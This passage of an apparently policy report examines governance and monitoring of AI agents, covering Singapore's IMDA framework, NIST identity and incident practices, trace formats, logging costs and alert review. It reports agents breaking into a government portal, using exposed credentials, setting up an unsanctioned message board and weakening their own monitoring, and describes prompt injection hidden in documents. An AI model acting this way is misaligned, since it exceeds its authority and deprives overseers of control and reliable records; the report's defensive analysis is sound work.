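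Consumers have less control. On 6 November, after Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Singapore, three agencies including IMDA told users to keep such agents away from bank, government and health accounts and to require approval for each important action. Berita Harian's *Pihak berkuasa S’pura gesa kawalan ketat terhadap kebebasan bertindak ejen AI* (2026), a Malay-language news report, adds that users are responsible for their agents' actions and could face legal consequences. That responsibility seems a heavy burden for someone who can't inspect the agent or read its full trace.

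### Guidance or binding law

The best argument for voluntary guidance is that regulators can issue and revise it quickly. IMDA revised its framework within four months, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and added indicators of automation bias and a section on risks from multi-agent systems. In May it also published advice on a specific product, OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with permissive default settings. But the main duties for high-risk systems in the EU's 2024 AI Act still don't apply. A detailed law on agents written in 2024 might already require the wrong things.

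However, frequent revision makes the framework harder to write into contracts. A company has to specify a version, or its supplier's duties could change whenever IMDA updates the text.

The opposing argument is that the framework binds no one. Deployers choose which failures to detect and how fast to respond, and the framework sets no penalty for failing to do either. Companies with the weakest monitoring can ignore it, and careful companies are the most likely to follow it. It also sets no deadline for reporting a failure to regulators or victims. At the January launch, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said it was "too early" to decide how to assign liability for an agent's mistakes, but that consumer protection law still applied, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*.

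Buyers could make the framework binding on suppliers by requiring compliance in contracts and public tenders. There are some signs that IMDA's guidance has influence. Mondaq observes that AI developers and deployers have used its earlier guidance, and Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* advises organisations to compare their agents with the new framework. But none of the published case studies mentions a contract or tender that requires compliance. GovTech could set such a condition when it extends its coding agents to contractors, though the case study doesn't mention a plan to do so.

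The case studies also do not show that the framework changed what companies do. GovTech's rollout began three months before the framework's first version appeared. Companies that measure an effect usually measure time or money. For example, Cyber Sierra says its agent cut the work of answering a security questionnaire from over 100 hours to 15 minutes. Companies submitted their own cases, and some sell the products they describe, so the cases are unlikely to include embarrassing failures.

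On 6 October, Teo said Singapore's government was studying stronger safeguards for essential services and other high-risk uses of AI, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* reports. These include independently verifiable evidence that safety measures work, and stronger regulatory oversight. The government is also reviewing how organisations report incidents involving AI. Teo opposed making AI developers give the government access to their models, arguing that a rigid requirement could lead them to share less information.

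That argument is weaker for incident reports. A developer may help a government test a model because both benefit, but it has less to gain from admitting a break-in that nobody has noticed. Another minister, Tan Kiat How, told parliament that organisations could not just wait for others to tell them about attacks, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies*. He is right that organisations need their own defences, but they may still not notice an attack, just as Services Australia never noticed OpenAI's agent.

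Firmer rules may come first in finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks, released guidelines on AI risk in October, according to The Business Times' *How human should an AI agent seem?*. In November, the government announced trials in which agents make payments within set limits and the institutions remain accountable, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime*.

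Singapore could pass a short law requiring deployers to monitor high-risk agents and report serious failures, and use IMDA's framework to explain how. IMDA could then revise the framework quickly as agents change. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already does something similar, with guidance on agents that refers back to binding duties.

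## NIST's work on agent standards

Like Singapore's IMDA, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance on agents, but it has published its work in pieces instead of as one framework. On 17 February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the aim is for agents to act securely for their users and work smoothly with other software. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the initiative's three lines of work.

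| Line of work | Plan | Known results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry-led standards | Hold technical meetings, find gaps in existing standards, write voluntary guidelines and take part in international standards bodies | A consultation on agent security, which closed in March; no finished agent standard |
| Community-led protocols (shared rules for how programs communicate) | Reduce barriers to protocols that work across products; the National Science Foundation funds secure open-source projects | No finished product |
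| Research on security and identity | Study how agents can prove who they are, and develop security tests | A concept paper on agent identity and ten design principles; a demonstration project and practice guide are to follow |

The initiative partly gathered existing work under one name. NIST had published the concept paper on 5 February and had approved a report on monitoring, which drew on workshops from 2025, four days before the launch.

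A September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its documents refer to "SI agents".

### The monitoring report

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) studied what practitioners find difficult about monitoring AI after release. They first reviewed 23 papers and drafted categories, partly by giving the papers' abstracts to three language models. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, revised the categories, and extended the review to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop participants' statements.

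The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 attendees, a total of 216, although the report elsewhere puts attendance at over 250. The report defines monitoring as any measurement after release, which includes both an annual user survey and a program that halts an agent. It distinguishes six kinds of monitoring, which would apply differently to the bank's onboarding agent.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | Example for the bank |
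|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Does the agent still read passports correctly after a model update? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | How often do requests to the credit agency fail? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Do employees understand the letters they approve? |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Can text hidden in an applicant's document redirect the agent? |
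| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and other rules? | Does each refusal include the reasons the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Are people in one district losing access to bank accounts? |

An agent that exceeds its authority does not clearly belong in any of these categories. The security category concerns attacks on the system, but in the Medicare case the agent was the attacker. Functionality monitoring might cover it, since the agent was not working as intended, but a team that monitors functionality by measuring accuracy may never check which websites the agent enters.

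Several of the problems in the report bear directly on failure detection:

- Organisations lack trusted standards for what to measure and which tools to use.
- They struggle to set baselines and thresholds. If the bank's refusal rate rises from 8% to 11%, the agent may have changed, or the applicants may have.
- They often have no correct answers to compare with the system's output. The bank may never learn whether an applicant it refused would have been a good customer.
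- Logs are scattered across systems. The bank, the model's developer and the credit agency may each hold part of one run, and privacy law or contracts may prevent them from sharing it.
- Employees use AI services through personal accounts, so their employer may not know there is anything to monitor.
- Models may behave differently when they are monitored.

One participant complained that the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. OpenAI ran into this problem with the alert of 27 June. Other participants asked who should do the monitoring and who could act on the findings.

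Rao and colleagues' report doesn't count how many participants raised each of these problems, so it can't show which matters most. Its literature review stopped in June 2025, before most of the evidence about agents in this reference report existed. The findings are presented as a guide to future research, so they don't give banks an alert threshold.

### How an agent could get its own identity

Monitoring also requires knowing which agent took an action. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting the methods that organisations already use to control access by employees and ordinary software. Identification establishes which agent is acting, authentication proves its identity, and authorisation determines what it may do. Delegation links the agent to the person it is working for.

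The paper is a plan for a project and a list of questions, so it contains no finished design. But it names existing standards that could cover most of the process. Suppose an employee called Helen asks the bank's onboarding agent to process application 4417. The standards could work together as follows:

1. The bank registers the agent and records who is responsible for it. A standard called SCIM can create the agent's account in each system it needs, and later remove it.
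2. When the agent starts, a program called SPIRE checks what software is running and issues it a cryptographic identity under the SPIFFE standard. This works like a staff pass that belongs to the agent alone.
3. Helen signs in through OpenID Connect, a standard for confirming a user's identity, and assigns the task.
4. The bank's authorisation server issues a token, a signed digital permit, using the OAuth standard. The token names Helen and the agent, covers only application 4417, and expires after ten minutes.
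5. The agent presents the token whenever it calls a tool. The customer database checks it against the bank's access rules and either allows or refuses the request.
6. The database records the time, the action, the result, the agent and Helen. The agent has no means of changing this record.

If the agent confuses the two Maria Silvas and tries to open the wrong file, number 4471, the database rejects the request because the token covers only 4417. This prevents the mix-up without a monitor that interprets names, and the rejection alerts the bank that something went wrong. The token would not help if Helen had typed the wrong application number, or if the agent wrote a misleading letter to the right applicant.

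With limited delegation, Amazon's Kiro agent would have received only the part of the engineer's authority that its task required. But that part is hard to define in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable, and what should happen when an agent combines data that are harmless separately but sensitive together.

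### Why detection needs a separate identity

Many organisations still let agents use employees' logins. NIST warned against this in a blog post of 27 August, which @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* describes in detail. When an agent uses a person's credentials, it is hard to tell who carried out an action, which matters especially for financial transactions and medical data.

The bank's log of the Maria Silva mix-up would look quite different under the two arrangements.

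| Log entry | The agent uses Helen's login | The agent has its own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Helen | Onboarding agent 7 |
| On whose authority | Not recorded | Helen |
| Task | Not recorded | Application 4417 |
| Action | Opened file 4471 | Tried to open file 4471 |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

Nothing looks wrong in the first log. Helen is allowed to open customer files, and the log gives a monitor no sign that she did not mean to open this one.

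A shared login also makes it harder to decide what is unusual. Opening three hundred files in four minutes may be normal for an agent, but for a person it suggests a stolen password. On a shared account, a monitor set for human behaviour will raise constant false alarms about the agent, and one set for the agent may miss an intruder.

Finally, the bank has to know which access to disable to stop the agent. Disabling Helen's account would stop her own work, and it might not stop the agent if the agent also had a separate access key. If the agent had its own identity, the bank could withdraw its access without affecting anyone else's.

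The August post also criticises long-lived access keys, because people leave them in configuration files and logs where others can find them. OpenAI's agents used exposed login details like these at Hugging Face. Short-lived credentials would leave fewer working keys for an agent or a thief to find. A technique called DPoP can also tie a token to its rightful holder, which makes a stolen copy harder to use.

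NIST also warns against relying on constant requests for human approval. It describes an alternative called a "flight plan", a range of actions that someone approves in advance and that the agent must stay within. A flight plan could also help a monitor, because it would express some of the task's requirements in a form that software can check.

### The ten design principles

NIST followed the concept paper with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October. According to Biometric Update, the tenets call for every agent to have its own identity, distinct from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for the agent's access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, and for its actions to be logged in a tamper-evident record that it can't alter.

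The tenets also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. This matters in a "confused deputy" attack, where somebody without access tricks a program that has it. An applicant might hide a sentence in a bank statement telling the agent to send her another customer's file. The agent may follow the instruction, but a database that checks only the token will still deny the request. NIST therefore holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", meaning that an organisation should not rely on the model to refuse bad instructions.

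NIST acknowledges that existing standards do not yet meet every tenet. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence plans to build demonstrations with commercially available products and then publish a practice guide. The concept paper limited the first stage to agents inside an organisation and excluded agents from untrusted outside sources. The tenets now also cover consumer uses, but an identity system works best where one organisation controls both the agent and the tools. Services Australia would have gained little from such a system, because OpenAI's agent broke in without needing to be granted access to the portal.

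### Practices for incidents in training and tests

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is the October document that best fits the Medicare case. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The EU AI Act largely does not cover such training and testing.

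The practices centre on the "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. These limits can be implicit, and the incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. The Medicare break-in would probably count, although it seems to fall outside California's and New York's definitions. The agents' earlier takeover of OpenAI's internal server would probably count too. The agencies also define a near-miss, which could include an agent that finds a way out of its sandbox but doesn't use it.

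The definition excludes actions that an attacker directs through hidden instructions, because the agencies count those actions as instructed. A bank that copied the definition into its alert rules would therefore need a separate rule for attacks like the one in the bank statement.

Several of the practices address weaknesses that appeared at OpenAI. The agencies advise developers to use infrastructure only once where possible and to limit agents to intended communication channels, which would rule out a message board like the one OpenAI's agents set up. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that, before restarting agents, developers should also check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. In July, OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after its tests resumed.

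To detect failures, developers should define each agent's permitted actions and place "canaries", which are decoys such as false passwords, where no agent should be able to reach them. No legitimate task requires a canary, so any attempt to use one is a strong sign of trouble, and false alarms should be rare. However, a canary detects only agents that try to use it.

Developers should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or is tampered with. Such a policy could have automatically stopped the two OpenAI agents that weakened their monitoring in early October. The agencies ask developers to notify affected parties and the government, but reporting is voluntary except where the law already requires it.

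### Security controls for agents

NIST also plans more detailed requirements based on Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. In August 2025 it proposed overlays for AI, each a selection of these controls adapted to a particular kind of system. They include one for single agents and another for systems of several agents.

The catalogue already has audit controls that call for records of what happened, when and where, the source, the outcome, and the people or programs involved. Other controls cover protecting and reviewing logs, and monitoring for attacks and unauthorised use. An agent overlay could specify how these apply to a run, for example by requiring a record of each tool call and of the person who delegated the task.

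The overlays could have more practical effect than the tenets. Federal agencies already have to select controls from the catalogue for most of their systems, and a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office separately requires them to monitor certain uses of AI. An overlay would give an agency's auditors something specific to check, but it would limit the detection lag only if it also set a deadline for reviewing alerts.

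### How a voluntary standard becomes obligatory

NIST can't fine a private company for ignoring its guidance, but others can make that guidance binding. The US Department of Defense did so with Special Publication 800-171, which NIST published in 2015 to protect sensitive government information on contractors' computers. A clause in defence contracts required contractors that handled such information to implement 800-171 by the end of 2017, and to require the same of subcontractors that handled the information.

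The publication contained 110 requirements, including one to trace each user's actions to that user. Contractors had to assess themselves and later report a score, with a maximum of 110. In 2021 a contractor called MORSECORP reported 104. The following year an outside consultant told the company that its real score was minus 142, but the company did not correct the figure until 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims that it had wrongly billed the government while failing to meet its security obligations.

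The case shows why precision matters when a buyer turns guidance into a contract term. An outsider could check which of the 110 requirements MORSECORP had met, but would find it much harder to score a company on whether it "monitors for unexpected activity". To enforce the October practices, a buyer would have to add details, such as which actions must trigger an alert and how soon someone must respond.

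Private buyers can use the same method. A bank could require its supplier to give each agent a separate identity and claim damages if the supplier did not. Smaller customers can benefit too if a large buyer persuades the supplier to change its standard product.

Statutes can also refer to standards. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices into their safety frameworks. It doesn't name NIST's documents or make any of them compulsory, but a developer that ignored the October practices would find it harder to write a convincing description. Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would give technical standards a more direct role, as the EU AI Act does with harmonised standards.

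Standards can also matter in court, because a person is usually liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A published standard can be evidence that a precaution was known and practical. It isn't conclusive, since a company may have used another method that worked as well, and following the standard may not be enough if the danger called for more precautions.

A company also cannot escape liability just because its competitors were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecasts that would have warned them. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but a US appeals court still held the owner responsible, because sets were cheap and reliable enough that a careful owner would have provided them.

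A victim of an agent failure could make a similar argument about a monitor or a separate agent identity. The argument would be strongest for precautions that already work in ordinary software, such as short-lived credentials, and weaker for AI monitors that still miss many failures. The victim would also have to prove which agent acted and on whose authority, which may be impossible if the agent used an employee's login.

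## Logging formats, agent software and the cost of monitoring

A court, a supervisor or a monitor can use only the records that an agent's software produces. Most businesses build their agents on someone else's framework, so the framework's developers largely decide what it records. *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a 2026 report by the Partnership on AI, found that frameworks don't reliably produce the records businesses need. Observability means how well people can tell what a system is doing from its records.

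*Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a monitoring gap on Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents. To find out what an agent did, a developer has to keep requesting a log that holds only recent entries. The paper lists eight missing functions, including a trace of the agent's path, a searchable history and alerts about unexpected behaviour. It rates the missing trace as a high-severity gap and the missing alerts as medium. That order suits a developer fixing bugs, but a bank would probably put the alerts first, because without them it may not know that there is a problem to investigate.

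Problems like these seem to be common. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey of 260 engineers and managers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Only 47% of the engineers who build agents said they could easily trace a failure end to end, and 52% said they discovered problems through customer complaints. Monte Carlo sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in these results.

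### What a usable trace contains

Engineers usually build a trace from spans. A span records one operation, such as a database call, with its start and end times, descriptive labels and the larger operation it belongs to. The spans form a tree, so a reader can follow a bad result back to the step that produced it. For the bank's onboarding agent, a trace of the Maria Silva mix-up might contain the following.

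| Record | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | Agent 7 begins application 4417 for Helen | Which task the later steps should serve |
| Model call | The model's name and version | Whether the supplier changed the model before the failure |
| Memory read | A note about Maria Silva, saved five weeks earlier | Whether the agent relied on old or false information |
| Tool call | Open customer file 4471 | That the file doesn't match the application |
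| Result | File opened without an error | Whether the action took effect |

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds the points at which the agent chose between courses of action, and links from each action to its cause. The links matter because a failure can appear many steps after its cause. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an outdated memory at step 3 and fails because of it at step 18. Ordinary spans don't record how old a memory is, so a reader could see that the agent used the memory but not that it was five weeks old.

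Ordinary monitoring also treats a service as healthy if it returns 200, the standard web code for success. The customer database would return 200 for file 4471 because it found and opened the file successfully. A monitor that counts errors would therefore report no errors.

If one agent hands part of a task to another, the two may produce separate traces that nobody can connect. *Observability for AI Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Seknametla, 2026) recommends recording a workflow identifier before an agent goes into use. If every span had the same identifier, the bank could gather all the work on application 4417 even if three agents had shared it.

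For coding agents, *Agent System Operations* (2026) suggests adding checkpoints, which are saved versions of the work at successive steps. Comparing two checkpoints shows exactly what the agent changed, even if the agent later misreports it. The bank could similarly save each applicant's record before the agent edits it.

### OpenTelemetry's unfinished format

The leading candidate for a common trace format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many companies already use for ordinary software. Its "semantic conventions" are agreed names for the data a program records. Without them, one framework might label a field "model" and another might label it "engine", and a monitor would need separate code for each.

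OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agent runs, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol, but they are still in development. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Boyu Wang (2026) reports that the project moved them into their own repository in June 2026 so that they could change independently of its other conventions. As of 21 August, that repository had no official release.

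Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes to the AI conventions in each version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 changed the format for recording conversations, because a separate entry for every message had made long conversations hard to search. It also renamed the field for the company that supplies the model from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name".

A small change like this can disable a monitor. Suppose the bank has a rule that raises an alert when an agent uses a model from an unapproved supplier. If the rule reads the old field and the updated framework fills in only the new one, the rule has nothing to check and, depending on how the bank wrote it, may never raise an alert again.

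To avoid such surprises, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tells existing tools not to switch to newer conventions unless users turn them on. This protects the bank's old rule, but two products can both follow OpenTelemetry and still use different names for the same thing. A buyer who asks only for "OpenTelemetry support" may therefore get records that its monitor can't read.

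### Who sets the norms

The companies that build agent software and sell monitoring tools have had the most visible influence on the logging format. According to OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability*, the first agent convention drew on a white paper by Google. OpenTelemetry then began work on a common convention for frameworks such as CrewAI, AutoGen and LangGraph, while allowing each framework to add its own. Separate conventions also cover Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI services of Microsoft and Amazon.

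These choices spread through default settings. Microsoft offers business customers a software kit whose records follow OpenTelemetry, so a company that uses the kit adopts the format without studying it. Monitoring companies then build their products around the same fields. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, a talk from May 2026, Zach Groves of the monitoring company Datadog points out that customers benefit too, because they can change suppliers without rebuilding their records and their existing rules for removing sensitive data still work.

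The format may serve engineering needs better than oversight. For example, counts of tokens, the small units of text by which model suppliers charge, help a company control its bill. A supervisor would care more about who authorised an action and whether anyone could reverse it. If the fields for this information are optional, a framework can leave them out and still follow the convention. Regulators and large buyers could ask for them while the format is still changing, which would be much cheaper than adding them to thousands of finished products.

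### The cost of keeping everything

Recording every detail of every run takes a lot of storage, partly because the same text gets logged repeatedly. A model normally retains nothing between calls, so the framework resends the history of the run at each step. If a run has 20 steps and each adds 5 kilobytes of text, the new text totals 100 kilobytes, but a log of everything sent to the model holds 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050 kilobytes. A log can avoid most of this repetition by storing each piece of text once and referring back to it.

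Snowflake, a data company that sells a monitoring product, says that agent traces contain more and larger spans than those of ordinary applications, and that teams often respond by sampling or discarding data. In a survey of 2,050 technical staff by Splunk, a Cisco subsidiary that also sells monitoring, 57% said their monitoring data had cost more than the systems it described, according to IT-Online's *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (2026). That figure isn't limited to agents.

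Srikumar and Nguyen consider it impractical for a bank to log every model call, reasoning step and tool call. They recommend recording less detail and cite network security as a precedent. Companies there learned to log perhaps one in 1,000 packets, the small units of data sent across a network.

Sampling works for problems that recur, because the next sample will probably catch them, but it is poor at catching rare events. Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can Actually Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) notes that Dapper, the Google system that today's tracing descends from, kept one trace in 1,024. That was enough to find slow software, but a record of who authorised each action would be missing 99.9% of its entries at that rate. If a bank's agents took 100 harmful actions a day and the bank logged one action in 1,000, it would record a harmful one about every ten days.

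The two positions are compatible if the bank samples by type of action. It could keep the log entry for every payment, letter and change to a customer's record, but for only a small share of routine file reads. A short record of an action needs about a kilobyte, so even at 100,000 actions a day, six months of records would take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Cost is therefore a poor reason not to record an agent's actions, though it is a good reason not to store everything the agent reads.

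### Private data in the log

A complete trace also copies much of what the agent handled. For the onboarding agent, that means passports, bank statements and letters about debts. The trace may also include passwords and access keys, which anyone who can read the log may be able to use to enter other systems. *Soei* (2026), which proposes a system for observing software agents, reports 1,326 records containing such secrets in its tests on real data.

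Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises customers to remove personal data before writing a log, and to keep audit records in storage that prevents changes. The order matters because a bank that writes a passport number to a log that can't be changed is unable to remove it when a customer asks or when the bank no longer has a reason to hold it.

But removing data can also remove the evidence of a failure. If the bank deletes every name and number, the log will show only that the agent opened a file, not that it was the wrong one. The bank could instead replace each customer's details with a code that stays the same throughout the run. An investigator would then see that the agent started with customer A and wrote to customer B, without learning who they were. A separate, better protected list could link the codes to names.

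Real-time monitoring makes this easier, because a monitor can read the full data as the agent works and store only its verdict and the coded record. But then nobody can later run a better monitor on the original data. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching old runs, which it could do only because it had kept them. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore want a common format to specify from the start what goes into a log, who can read it and how long it is kept.

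### Records split between organisations

Even a bank with excellent logs may have a record of only part of a failure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, warns that failures can arise between agents that no single organisation controls. It distinguishes three settings by how much governance the agents share, and each poses a different problem for record-keeping.

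Under *singular governance*, one organisation runs all the agents. A bank whose onboarding agent passes cases to its own fraud agent has the authority to require both to use the same workflow identifier, though it may still have trouble getting two departments to cooperate.

*Federated governance* covers several organisations that have agreed on rules for a shared environment. Suppose the credit agency has an agent too, and the bank's agent asks it for the wrong Maria Silva's history. The bank's log shows a request and an answer, while the agency's log shows how its agent chose between two people with the same name. If both logs carry the same identifier, the companies can join the relevant parts after a complaint without opening the rest of their records to each other. The companies also have to keep their logs for similar periods. If the agency deletes its logs after 30 days and the applicant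 complains after 60, the bank's log may not be enough to explain the mistake.

In *open environments*, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority, and the parties involved may have no contract that lets them request anything from each other. This was the case at Hugging Face in July, when neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could link the attack to OpenAI's agents from its own records alone.

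Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but their distinction suggests where a rule can help. An organisation can fix its own records, and business partners can agree by contract to connect theirs. Organisations with no existing relationship need a legal duty to keep records and a contact point that responds quickly to reports of suspicious activity.

### Should the trace include the model's reasoning?

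A model's chain of thought can reveal problems that its tool calls don't show. If the onboarding agent writes "the applicant's consent is missing, but I can probably continue", a monitor can hold the credit search before it runs. Srikumar and Nguyen note that the 2026 International AI Safety Report calls for monitoring this reasoning for signs of unsafe plans. OpenAI's replays of the Hugging Face attack suggest that the reasoning can give an early warning.

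Written reasoning may not remain this useful as evidence. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Reid and colleagues caution that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last. Written reasoning can also misrepresent why a model acted, as Singapore's framework warns, so a reassuring explanation is weak evidence that an action was safe.

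Storing all of an agent's reasoning is expensive, and the text may repeat an applicant's private details. A sensible compromise would be to let a monitor read all the reasoning the supplier makes available, but store it only for consequential actions and for the steps around an alert. The record of what the agent did should come from the tools and databases. That record will still be useful if a future model's reasoning becomes unreadable or its supplier stops providing it.

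### How many alerts people can review

Better records help only if someone can act on the alerts they produce. Suppose a large bank's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900. These numbers are invented, but the monitor is much better than those that Zhao and colleagues and others have tested on agents. The bank could add a second check that examines only flagged actions and keeps 95% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

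| Each day | One monitor | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 95 | About 90 |
| False alerts | 999 | About 50 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 64% |
| Review time at five minutes each | 91 hours | 12 hours |
| Harmful actions missed | 5 | About 10 |

With one monitor, fewer than one alert in ten is real, even though the monitor correctly classifies 99% of acceptable actions. Only one action in a thousand is harmful, so a 1% error rate on acceptable actions produces more false alerts than there are harmful actions. For half its alerts to be real, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Alerts also become less reliable as agents get safer. If the agents took only ten harmful actions a day and the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, fewer than 1% of alerts would be real.

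Ninety-one hours is a full day's work for about twelve people. IBM's *Observabilitas di Era Agentik*, an Indonesian-language article, cites a report by security company Vectra that security teams receive an average of 4,500 alerts a day and can respond to only about a third. Four reviewers working eight hours each would get through 384 of the bank's alerts a day, also about a third. After a week, nearly 5,000 alerts would be waiting. If staff reviewed them in order, the bank's detection lag for a new alert would be about 13 days, even with a monitor that flags an action within a second.

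False alarms also add up over a run. If each application takes 20 actions, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. A blocking monitor would then wrongly stop about 900 of the bank's 5,000 applications a day. The second check would reduce that to about 50. A supplier that advertises a 1% false-alarm rate should therefore say whether it means 1% of actions or 1% of runs.

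The second check saves 79 hours of review a day but misses about five more harmful actions. That is probably a good trade for reminder letters. For large payments, the bank might prefer that people review every alert from the first monitor, since there would be far fewer alerts.

The calculation also assumes that the two checks make independent errors, which is unlikely if both use the same model. If the second check removed only half of the false alerts, about 590 alerts would remain, 15% of them real, and reviewing them would take 49 hours. A bank should therefore measure the two checks together on its own cases instead of multiplying the separate rates their suppliers advertise.

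### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Two-stage checking can also reduce the compute needed for monitoring. Anthropic uses classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to detect jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a new classifier that was more robust than its predecessors but used 50% more compute. Anthropic therefore put a smaller classifier in front of it that uses about a third as much compute. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the larger one.

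Anthropic can let the first stage raise many false alarms because it passes exchanges on instead of refusing them. If running the larger classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the two stages together take about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for roughly 77% of that, which matches the paper's figure.

Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation its classifiers require from 23% to about 1%. The split into two stages explains only part of this reduction, since by itself it saves a little over half. The paper also mentions newer underlying models and more efficient ways of running the classifiers, which probably contributed to the rest.

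A bank can't assume that it would get the same result, because these classifiers look for misuse, and a dangerous request is often recognizable from its text alone. If an agent uses the credit history of the wrong Maria Silva, the refusal letter may look normal, so a monitor has to compare it with the application to catch the error. For some failures, the first stage could cost even less than Anthropic's, such as a rule that compares two file numbers. For others, such as unfair treatment of one district, there may be no cheap first stage.

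### What a rule can reasonably demand

A rule can require a short record of every action that changes something outside the agent, including the task, the agent, the person on whose authority it acted, and the result. These records are cheap to store, and nobody can investigate a failure without them. The developer of the agent's software should have to make such records possible, since a small business can't add them to a product it has bought. The deployer can be responsible for keeping and using them.

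Making OpenTelemetry's format compulsory would be premature, because a law that named a particular version could be out of date within months. Lawmakers could instead list the information a trace must contain and require developers to document their field names, so that a monitor can translate them. Once the format is stable, a regulator could recognise it as one way to comply, much as the EU does with harmonised standards.

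A single required catch rate for monitors would suit neither payments nor letters. A supervisor could ask a bank how many failures its monitor catches in tests on the bank's own kind of work, how many alerts it expects each day, and how many its staff can review. The supervisor could then use simple multiplication to check whether the plan is realistic. The supervisor should also ask who is responsible for monitoring, because 38% of respondents in the Splunk survey said their organisation had no clearly defined responsibility for monitoring AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*.

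Deadlines should cover the decision as well as the alert, and they should depend on what the agent is about to do. A flagged reminder letter can wait until the afternoon, but a flagged payment should stay on hold until somebody has looked at it, even if the queue is long. The bank can then shorten the queue by hiring more reviewers, buying a better monitor or giving its agents fewer payments to make.

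## What public consultation has changed

The Partnership on AI wants people to discuss architectural norms before companies deploy agents widely. Several public bodies asked for comments on agents in 2026, so it is possible to check what such discussion achieves. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) left the clearest record because it published a draft, a list of respondents, and a final text. Its advice on agents became somewhat stronger, but the change is hard to attribute to any one respondent.

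### Collingridge's dilemma

The argument for discussing norms early goes back to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and other technologies depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge cited an early British royal commission on the car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

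Both halves of the dilemma apply to agents. A developer can easily add a field naming the person who authorised an action while a framework is new, but changing the format later can disable monitors that customers have built around it. But someone commenting on agents in 2024 probably would not have warned that hundreds of them might set up a message board on a server meant for software packages.

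Collingridge recommended favouring decisions that people can easily reverse, and continuing to look for evidence that they were wrong. That makes some norms safer to settle early than others. A developer can agree to record every payment and build a working stop button without knowing how an agent will fail. A list of forbidden behaviours depends much more on predicting those failures, so it is more likely to need revision.

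### The FSB's draft and final text

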